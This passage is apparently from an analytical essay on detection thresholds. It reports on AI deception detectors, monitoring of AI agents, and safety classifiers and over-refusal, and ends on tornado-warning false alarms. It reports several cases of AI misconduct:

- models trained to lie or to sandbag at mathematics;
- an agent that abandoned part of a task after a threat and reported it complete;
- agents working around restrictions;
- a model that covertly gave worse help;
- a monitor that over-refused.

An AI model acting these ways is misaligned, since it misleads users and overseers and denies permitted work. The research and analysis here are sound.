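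A mismatch can also arise in the code. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) reported that their probe caught 96 percent of a set of role-played lies at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce this and found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the honest samples, although the probe classified each sample by its average score. When they set the threshold on whole samples, detection fell to 73.2 percent.

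### Lies that a model learned in training

In the tests so far, researchers instructed or pressured models to misbehave. A model that picked up a hidden aim during training and lied to protect it would be more worrying. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether detectors work on both kinds of lie.

For the first kind, they prompted 31 models to lie or tell the truth about general knowledge. For the second, they trained 13 models to hide something. Some responded as if the user was a woman, for example by choosing feminine word forms when translating into French, but when asked, said they didn't know the user's gender. Others invented academic citations or did badly at mathematics on purpose.

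The team set three of its detectors to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. It measured them by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers the detector doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column is a rough calculation of what the scores imply if the 1 percent false-alarm rate also held in these tests.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie | Implied detection of trained lies |
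|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1% |

In the million-conversation example, if the detection rate were 5 percent instead of 90, the break-even cost ratio would rise from 111 to about 2,000. A company that had tested its detector only on prompted lies would have no warning of this.

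A fourth detector, an LLM that read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the test was easier for it. Cooney and colleagues needed evidence that the model knew better, so they kept only lies that its reasoning revealed.

Probes have improved since then. In October 2026, four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, just over 0.8 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at mathematics. They argue that this last model may not believe it has the hidden aim in the setting where they questioned it, so its denial might not be a lie. It isn't clear that the probes were responsible for the good results, because comparing how likely the model was to admit the aim with how likely it was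 to deny it gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Neither team tested a model that had learned to evade its detector, which could lower detection further.

### Can anyone label the test cases?

Measuring either error rate requires knowing which test cases are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a case as strategic therefore requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

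A model can make a false statement without planning to deceive. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may similarly be following a reflex. A model may also be playing a role. One widely used test tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House and gives it a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply read like a scene from a thriller, with descriptions of its posture and steady voice. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

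A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini had probably updated its belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

Wrong labels distort the measured rates of both missed deception and false alarms. If 300 of 1,000 test cases labelled deceptive were really play-acting, a perfect detector of deception would appear to catch only 70 percent of the deceptive cases, while a useless detector that responded only to play-acting would appear to catch 30 percent. If the conversations labelled honest contain deception that nobody noticed, it will count as a false alarm when the detector finds it.

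Hollinsworth and colleagues cite these objections and respond by narrowing the target. Their probes look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false, whatever it intends by them. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the output of a tool.
- The model gives the true answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie.
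- The model could not have done well in training without learning the truth.

They trained the probes on the first kind, along with some well-known facts, so that the labels wouldn't depend on guesses about any particular model. To apply the probes to sabotage, they turned actions into statements. After each step they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and filled in "yes" and "no" as the agent's answers. The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers measured how suspicious the step was. Smith and colleagues had suggested a similar use of follow-up questions, but they expected much of the difficulty to remain even with the narrower target, since someone still has to establish what the model believes.

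The narrower target makes labelling more reliable. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of their labels are wrong, which is good for training data but far too many for measuring rare deception in ordinary use. At that rate, people labelling a million conversations would get about 7,400 wrong, when only 100 of the conversations are deceptive.

It also leaves out deception by true statements. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add songs to a playlist and remove others. After a notice threatened its future eligibility, the model abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and told the user only about the additions. A detector of false statements could miss this unless someone asked the right follow-up question.

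Checking for more kinds of deception can also lower the detection rate. When Zhang and colleagues combined their probe for false claims with probes for omissions and evasive wording, detection at a 2 percent false-alarm rate fell from 21 of 37 runs to 14 of 39. The two extra runs can't explain that drop. More likely, the three probes had to share one allowance of false alarms, so each needed a stricter threshold.

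### What happens after a flag

Smith and colleagues conclude that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps, such as pausing the use of a model, on the strength of its results. A cheap response needs much less evidence. If catching a deceptive conversation is worth $10,000, the company in the opening example could accept these false-alarm rates:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
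|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | $0.10 | No limit |
| Review by a person | $20 | 4.5% |
| Halting the work | $5,000 | 0.018% |

If each check costs ten cents, the company should check every conversation and doesn't need the first detector. Halting work over a single flag would require a false-alarm rate less than one-fiftieth of the lowest rate at which any of these studies measured detection.

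The company can combine these responses. Suppose a second check catches 90 percent of the deceptive conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It would miss nine deceptive conversations that the first check caught, leaving 81 along with about 100 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9 percent to 45 percent, and the break-even cost ratio would fall to 1.2. A person can read 181 conversations in a few days.

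The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the play-acting that triggered the first check also triggers the second, and the second clears only half of the false alarms, about 5,000 remain and precision is 1.6 percent. The second check should have information that the first one lacked, as Qian's proof about lookalike tasks implied.

OpenAI uses several of these responses in monitoring its own AI agents. In March 2026 the company said it was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Its most powerful model at the time read everything the agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning, and more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. One weakness of using a model to monitor a copy of itself is that both may have the same flaw. A member of the monitoring team said OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, on the same sessions.

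OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less drastic response. When a long-running agent appears to be getting around a restriction, a monitor can pause that session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue. A false alarm therefore takes only a few minutes of the user's attention. OpenAI made the first version "deliberately conservative" and then adjusted it to interrupt people less. Starting conservative makes sense when misses do serious harm and false alarms do little, because the false alarms provide data for setting a better threshold. But the user wants the work finished and may be too quick to let the agent continue.

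By August, OpenAI had evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, and it had slowed some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system with several stages. Classifiers that read the model's activations check every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. A likely violation of a critical security boundary sets off a top-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

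The early stages are necessary because there are so many tokens. If the classifiers paged staff directly, even one false alarm per million tokens would mean a thousand pages per billion tokens.

The 30-minute rule lets work continue when an alert is new, but reverses the default after half an hour, when the burden of proof shifts to whoever wants to keep going. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and letting a real breach continue costs $50 million. The cost ratio is 500, so the teams should pause if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the alert is real, and requiring conclusive evidence of a false alarm is about right. If a breach would cost only $1 million, the threshold would be 9 percent, and the teams should often let the work continue despite some remaining doubt.

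The rule also gives an agent time to do a lot of harm during a real breach. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, so a breach could last for an hour before anyone has to stop it. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would avoid that, but every false alarm would then interrupt the work, even those that staff could have dismissed in five minutes.

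Monitoring also costs money when nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For a chatbot whose conversations cost one cent each, that would be $2,000 per million conversations, or about $22 for each deceptive conversation caught in the opening example. For an agent whose sessions cost $5, it would be about $11,000 per catch, which is more than the $10,000 the catch was worth, even before counting false alarms.

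### One conversation or a whole model?

A flag may also count as evidence against the model itself. Both errors are then far more serious, since a false alarm could delay a model that took months to build, and a miss could lead to the release of a deceptive model to millions of people.

If testers hold 1,000 conversations with an honest model, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will flag about 10 of them. The chance that it flags none is about 1 in 23,000, so rejecting every model with a flag would reject almost every honest one. Counting the flags works better. A model that deceived people in 5 percent of conversations would get about 55 flags, and a limit of 25 would separate it from the honest model almost perfectly if the false alarms were independent. A mediocre detector can therefore expose a model that deceives often.

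Counting flagged conversations doesn't work for detecting rare deception. If a model deceived people in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the detector would flag 1.009 percent of its conversations instead of 1 percent. Testers would need about 11 million conversations to distinguish those rates reliably, and they would need to know the detector's false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. Nobody knows it that precisely when the labels are doubtful. Testers would have to read the flagged conversations and look for one that is convincing evidence of deception on its own.

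They could also be testing in the wrong setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with non-paying users. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers. When the same model denied the aim to a non-paying user, the probe flagged 2 percent of its answers, no more than chance, so someone who tested it only from a free account would have cleared it. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the aim when talking to non-paying users.

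Even in the right setting, a clean result is less reassuring when the detection rate is low. Cooney and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a certain hidden goal. Suppose the chance is 10 percent before the test. A clean result from a detector with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms lowers it to 1.1 percent. The better of their two probes has an implied detection rate of 31 percent on trained lies, which would lower the chance only to 7.2 percent with the same false alarm rate. They concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

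The same caution applies to a clean record in deployment. In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitoring had found agents working around restrictions but no real cases of sabotage or scheming. If a monitor that catches 90 percent of deception finds none in a million conversations, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 300,000. If the monitor catches only 5 percent, the true rate could still be 1 in 17,000.

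## When does blocking harmless requests cost more than it prevents?

Besides using deception detectors to monitor a model, companies check what people ask it to do and block requests that look dangerous. A well-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026.

Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback. The classifiers blocked almost everything in biology, although Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

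As with flags for deception, blocking costs more than it prevents when the number of harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one exceeds the cost ratio.

The 5 percent figure doesn't show which side of that line Fable 5 was on. It includes any sessions in which the user was dangerous, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, although a practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief treated it as one. It is also an average across very different users. If 3 in 100 sessions involved biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate would rise by only 3 percentage points, but a biology student would be interrupted in every biology session.

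### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions

Anthropic's main reason was how much harm a miss could do. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. Some of the evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one.

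Six pairs is a small sample, and the task was defensive. Still, the result suggests that the model can replace some of the rare expertise that limits who could make a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its risk threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Dangerous biology can also look just like useful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier given only the request may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who imitates one.

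The other reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A delay in effect blocks every honest user, so interrupting a few percent of sessions is clearly better if those are the only two options. This argument justifies a crude classifier at launch, but it gets weaker every week afterwards because the company can use the time to build a better one.

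Anthropic blocked some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A safety margin is a low threshold for blocking, which a high cost ratio can justify. It also helps against people who try to trick the classifier. If a trick makes a request look only slightly safer, it may get an attacker answers only to requests within the margin, which are mostly harmless. Without a margin, the same trick would work on dangerous requests.

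Blocking has to be worthwhile even for the least suspicious requests it covers, not just on average. If answering a dangerous request does a million times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile where 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous but not where 1 in 10 million is.

### What the August update changed

In August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

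If people kept asking the same questions, about 85 percent of the old fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer, so the old classifier's precision was at most about 15 percent, even counting every remaining fallback as a correct alarm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, describes the 85 percent more narrowly, as a drop in how often the classifiers fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is right, the total number of fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85 percent.

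Raising a classifier's threshold for blocking reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a classifier as good as the better factory alarm (*d′* = 2.6) blocks 95 percent of harmless biology questions. It would then miss about 1 in 90,000 dangerous requests. Raising the threshold until it blocks 85 percent fewer harmless questions would increase the miss rate to about 6 percent.

A better classifier can reduce both errors, as happened with the earlier Anthropic design that Fable 5's classifiers follow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that refused only 0.05 percent of traffic, used much less compute and resisted attacks better. These gains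 came partly from screening every exchange with a probe that needs little compute and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two stages.

In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, which could make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving and the safety margin shrinking. Moving the boundary alone would have let through some additional dangerous requests, and the better training may or may not have made up for that.

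Knowing what share of dangerous requests the classifier caught before and after the change would settle this, but Anthropic didn't publish those figures. It said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research (research with both legitimate and harmful uses). That could mean the classifier catches 99.9 percent of them or 95 percent.

Suppose a million biology requests include 10 dangerous ones, and the old classifier caught 99.9 percent of those while blocking 95 percent of the harmless ones. An update that cuts those false alarms by 85 percent lets through about 807,500 more harmless requests. If each fallback costs the user ten cents, the update is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than the amount in the last column.

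| Detection rate after the update | Extra misses per million requests | Harmless requests freed per extra miss | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (no change) | 0 | – | No limit |
| 99.8% | 0.01 | 81 million | $8.1 million |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9 million | $900,000 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 1.6 million | $165,000 |

A biological attack could cost far more than any of these amounts, but few misses would lead to one. If an attack cost $100 billion and 1 in 100,000 misses led to one, the average miss would cost $1 million. The update would then be worthwhile as long as the detection rate stayed above about 99.1 percent.

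Loosening the safeguards was probably worthwhile, because most of the newly allowed questions would not help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a user's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Letting Fable 5 explain that is unlikely to add any misses. The argument is weaker for questions near the new boundary, where a published detection rate would be most useful.

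A company can also reduce false alarms without improving its classifier, by changing what it considers dangerous. Fable 5.1 interrupts coding sessions over cybersecurity about 60 percent less often than Fable 5, partly because it is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Blocking a search for vulnerabilities used to count as a correct alarm and now counts as a false one.

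At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, so a missed harmful request could do more damage. This is consistent with its decision to stop blocking something useful to defenders.

### When a weaker model answers instead

A false alarm does less harm if a weaker model answers the request than if the request is refused. Someone who asks Fable 5 how vaccines work and gets an answer from Opus loses very little. But attackers also get an answer, so this fallback protects the public only to the extent that the weaker model is less useful to them.

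Suppose refusing an honest user costs $2, and refusing an attacker prevents $1 million of harm on average. The cost ratio is 500,000. If blocked requests instead fall back to Opus, the honest user loses only ten cents, and the attacker can still do a tenth of the harm, so blocking prevents $900,000. The cost ratio rises to 9 million, which makes blocking worthwhile for requests that are much less likely to be dangerous.

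A fallback works best for easy questions. A chemist designing a new drug needs the same advanced abilities that an attacker would, so a fallback that stops the attacker also denies the chemist most of what they wanted. Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* offers some evidence of how much performance drops when safeguards divert demanding tasks to a fallback model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks diverted to it. The overall pass rate of 22.0 percent implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is only a rough guide to the loss.

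Fallbacks aren't automatic when a developer's own software calls Fable 5 directly. By default, the request is blocked and the software gets a reason, unless the developer has switched on the fallback or written one. A false alarm can then stop a long automated job partway through, which does much more harm than a slightly worse answer would.

### When the company knows who is asking

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and often the main difference between a tester and a criminal is permission. Both may make the same request, so Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk hacking tasks on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

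Checking who users are lowers the share of requests that are dangerous. If answering a dangerous request is 500,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, as before, blocking is worthwhile when more than about 1 request in 500,000 is dangerous. If 1 in 100,000 virology requests from the public is dangerous, the company should block them. If checks on employers and laboratories reduce that to 1 in 10 million, the default should switch to answering, even though the questions, the model and the possible harm are the same.

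Anthropic runs separate access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The life sciences programme lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers. It offers less restricted services to selected institutions after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls.

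Verified access also affects people without it. If half of all honest virology requests move to the verified programme and the dangerous ones stay outside, the share of dangerous requests among those remaining roughly doubles. Blocking virology requests from the public becomes easier to justify, and it also does less damage, because many of the people it hurt most now have verified access.

Approving selected users for access does little for a student, a small laboratory or a researcher in an excluded country. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. If a company approves an impostor, it may miss every dangerous request that person makes, so approving a user needs a stricter standard than answering a single question.

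### When the same help is available elsewhere

The harm caused by a miss is the harm an attacker does with the model's help minus the harm they would have done without it. If other tools would have helped just as much, the difference is close to zero.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The company has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for how serious it is when someone gets past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, with each level several times worse than the last. In its example, a model finds Log4Shell for an attacker. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this rates as severe. The same output scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

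If answering a request would add no harm, blocking it isn't worthwhile even when it certainly comes from a criminal, at least if harm is all that counts. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5 by trying to block only searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, with a safety margin.

Anthropic didn't follow the same reasoning in June, after Amazon researchers reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards and the US government's response led the company to withdraw the model for a time. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By the Log4Shell standard, this failure did the public almost no harm. Anthropic still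 trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the company says it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Judged only by harm from cyberattacks, that looks like a poor trade. It makes more sense for the company, since the report had led to its best product being taken off the market. A miss can hurt a company much more than it hurts the public, and users bear most of the harm from false alarms, so a company may have good commercial reasons to block too much.

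The argument from availability also lets the least careful developer set the standard for all of them, because each can point to the others. And a tool that exists elsewhere may be slower or harder to use than a chatbot. So a developer should compare its model with what a typical attacker would otherwise use, and repeat the comparison as other models improve.

### What false alarms cost defenders and safety researchers

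Security workers quickly noticed the classifiers. SC Media reported that researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, had found that the classifiers blocked harmless tasks. The practitioner in SecurityBrief said that terms "central to routine defensive work" often triggered a fallback, including "CVE", the label for a publicly known vulnerability.

These false alarms can cause the same kind of harm the classifiers are meant to prevent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 blocked requests from defenders leaves a vulnerability unfixed, and an attacker later uses it to do $100,000 of damage. Each false alarm then costs $100 on average, instead of the ten cents in the earlier example, so the cost ratio is a thousand times lower. Anthropic says that defenders gain more than attackers do from finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities, which is a reason to set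 the threshold for blocking that work much higher than the one for blocking malware writing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into the same problem with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which they also tried as a monitor in their sabotage tests. They left it out of their main comparison because it blocked too many requests. Out of 21,720 steps by one agent, it refused to rate 3,434, including about half of the dangerous steps and about 5 percent of the harmless ones. Most of the refusals cited Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity.

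A refusal was therefore evidence of sabotage, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. The researchers tried to use this by giving every refused step the highest suspicion score. Opus 5.5 then caught 63 percent of the dangerous steps while flagging 4.8 percent of the harmless ones. Their best probe caught 94 percent at a similar false-alarm rate. The Opus monitor couldn't reach a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent per step, because it refused more harmless steps than that. When refusals were counted as clean results instead, it did no better than guessing, so under either scoring method a safeguard against misuse made a leading model much less useful for catching sabotage.

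The models themselves don't seem to refuse safety research requests especially often. On requests for help with safety-related code, Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any Claude model tested up to its release, and Fable 5's was only slightly higher. The problem with Opus 5.5 came from the filter around the model, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

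Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of restriction. If someone seemed to be working on frontier AI development, such as systems for training very large models, Fable 5 would still answer but would give worse help without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording from the system card. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

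Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even though they were frustrating. He called the hidden restriction "appalling", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Critics also feared that the restriction would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

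*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's reason for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn how it works, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so the company could release it quickly with very few false alarms.

But hiding a safeguard makes each false alarm much more harmful. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that people can work around a refusal they can see, but can't detect a silent drop in quality. For example, a student whose small model trains badly because an AI deliberately wrote poor code may spend weeks looking for the mistake, or give up on an idea that would have worked.

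The harm also extends beyond the 0.03 percent. If any bad answer might be deliberate, every AI researcher has to wonder whether ordinary errors are deliberate, including the great majority whom the safeguard never affects. A false-alarm rate doesn't measure this loss of trust, because it includes only the requests that the safeguard affected.

Anthropic reversed the policy a day after launch. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like flagged requests about biology. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made the wrong trade-off, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. In effect, Anthropic accepted that risk so that each false alarm would do less damage.

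Making the safeguard visible didn't resolve every objection. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. A company that blocks potential competitors may count its own lost business as part of the harm from failing to block a dangerous request, which is a reason to let someone else check its estimate.

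### Answering part of the question

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to change what an answer contains instead of passing the request to a fallback. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, and then either answered in full or refused. Safe-completion training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping the answer itself safe. Someone who asks how a dangerous chemical reaction works might get the general chemistry and safety advice, but no quantities or step-by-step instructions.

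The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so a dangerous answer gets a low reward however helpful it is, and so does a safe but unhelpful one. The method suits dual-use questions because the model doesn't have to guess the user's intent. A false alarm does less harm because an honest user still gets most of what they need, and a miss gives an attacker less help.

Safe-completion has limits that a fallback doesn't. Some tasks, such as writing a program that exploits a vulnerability, have no partial answer that is both useful and safe. An attacker may also collect harmless-looking pieces from many answers. Anthropic's reviewers tested Mythos 5 with a synthetic user who asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and the model refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers had provided. A model that uses safe-completions also has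 to consider its earlier answers, and an attacker can get around this by spreading the questions over several accounts.

### Why over-refusal tests show so little

Early tests of over-refusal looked for obvious mistakes. Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) used 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright.

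Current models rarely block harmless requests. The system card for Fable 5 reports a test that used harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in seven languages, and a matching set of harmful prompts.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through the developer interface, without a system prompt | 0.01% | 3.06% |
| Fable 5 on the claude.ai website | 0.49% | 1.49% |

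The website adds instructions that make the model more cautious. Much like lowering a threshold, this raises refusals of harmless prompts by 0.48 percentage points and reduces harmful answers by 1.57 points. If 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful and these rates carry over, the extra caution is worthwhile when a harmful answer is more than about 305 times as bad as refusing a harmless request.

But an over-refusal rate of 0.01 percent seems inconsistent with classifiers that interrupt up to 5 percent of sessions. The two figures probably differ because the test counts a prompt as refused only if the user gets no real answer. Anthropic ran the test with the fallback active, so an answer from Opus would not count as a refusal. The test also covers general policy areas, so it may contain few of the biology questions that caused most of the complaints.

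Other tests can err in the opposite direction and overstate what users lose when harmless requests are blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. Opus's weaker answers probably can't explain so large a drop, so the test may have marked blocked questions as wrong. A biologist using the website would have seen a much smaller drop, while a developer without a fallback might have seen all of it.

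A more useful test would measure how much the safeguards worsen users' results, with separate figures for patients, students, security workers and researchers. Anthropic could do this by giving the same harmless tasks to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since they are the same model with different safeguards.

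## How do people and models respond to a cautious rule?

The formula for choosing a threshold treats the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate as fixed. But a cautious rule can change how people and models behave. Residents may start ignoring the siren, a model in training may learn which lies its detector misses, and a user may switch to another chatbot after a refusal. The rule may then prevent less harm than the formula predicts, and in some cases it increases harm.

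### Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

A tornado warning protects someone only if forecasters issue it and the person acts on it. The share of people in danger who take shelter because of a warning is therefore

detection rate × share who heed warnings.

Lowering the threshold for a tornado warning raises the share of tornadoes that get one but may reduce the share of people who heed warnings. US forecasters issue warnings for about 70 percent of confirmed tornadoes. Raising that to 77 percent would protect more people only if the share who heed warnings fell by less than one-eleventh.

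About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm *ratio*, which equals 1 minus precision and so differs from the false-alarm rate.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression model of casualties from 1986 to 2004 to test whether similar tornadoes did more harm in parts of the country with a higher false-alarm ratio. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. The results held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

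False alarms affected tornado casualties about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the opposite. If they are right, people's reduced attention to warnings was already cancelling the gain from extra caution.

Casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area about what they had done. Most thought false alarms were rare, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most areas. The official ratio didn't predict what people believed, but where it was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18 percent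 lower.

It is odd that people would respond to a ratio they don't notice. They may copy their neighbours, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. But a real effect could have been hard to detect, because the average ratio was already about 87 percent. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, which could easily happen by chance in a county with only two or three warnings.

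PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington study as the first evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as finding that lowering the false-alarm ratio didn't significantly change compliance. Both could be accurate if only large changes in the ratio affect compliance.

People may also respond to a warning late rather than ignore it. After repeated false sirens in the town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. When a tornado is minutes away, that delay could matter as much as ignoring the warning.

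US forecasters have already become less cautious. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, their skill hadn't changed, but they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning", so they now miss more tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons saw merit in the change, and the casualty study supports it, but the largest survey doesn't. A sensible compromise is to start by removing the false alarms that can be cut with few extra missed tornadoes, since that helps whichever study is right.

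### When staff get too many alerts

A doctor may get several computer alerts per patient, whereas residents get only a few tornado warnings a year. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether clinicians gradually become numb to an alert or just have too many to sort through. It studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

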